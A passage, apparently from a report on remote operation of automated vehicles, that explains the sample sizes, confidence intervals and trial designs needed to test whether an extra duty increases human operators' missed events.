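(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

The sample size needed to test an additional duty depends on the significance level, the desired chance of detecting a real difference, how much the results vary by chance, and the size of the difference the employer wants to detect. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the required sample, so ruling out a small increase in misses takes a very large sample.

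Most experiments on remote operation had other aims and fewer events.

| Experiment | People | Events in one condition |
|---|---|---|
| Coventry, five cars (Bogg and Birrell) | 24 | About 180 tempting stops |
| Coventry, amber border missing (Bogg and Birrell) | 24 | 48 tempting and 48 harmless stops |
| Left turns in fog with boxes (Schrank and colleagues) | 37 | 222 turns |
| Roadworks, four requests, one set of controls (Colley and colleagues) | 23 | 92 requests |
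| One way of advising a vehicle (Nick and colleagues) | 18 | 108 requests |

These studies could still detect large effects. If the collision rates in fog were simple proportions of turns, about 30 turns per condition would have been enough to detect a fall from 41% to 11%. But studies of this size could easily fail to detect that a duty had doubled a 5% miss rate.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that a duty is safe. If operators miss 10 of 200 events without the duty and 16 of 200 with it, the difference is three percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points fewer misses to 8 points more. The duty might be harmless, or it might have more than doubled the misses. A better approach is for the employer to decide beforehand how large an increase would be unacceptable, and to approve the duty only if the whole interval lies below that.

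The figure of 430 also assumes that events are independent, but events handled by the same person are not fully independent. If each condition used different operators, and each operator handled 18 events, even a slight correlation of 0.05 between one person's results would raise the number of events needed to about 800 per condition. Testing the same people with and without the duty reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because the duty may affect some people more than others.

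Such a trial is possible but would take many shifts. If 18 operators each worked three eight-hour shifts with the duty and three without it, and the employer planted one event an hour, the trial would produce 432 events per condition. Most operators would meet far fewer events in service, so they may be more alert during the trial than on an ordinary day. If the employer planted only one event per shift, it would need eight times as many shifts to produce the same number of events.

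Small employers could share a trial if their operators do the same job with the same vehicles and screens. They would have to repeat at least part of the trial after a major software update, because an update can change which problems reach the operator and how they look on the screen.
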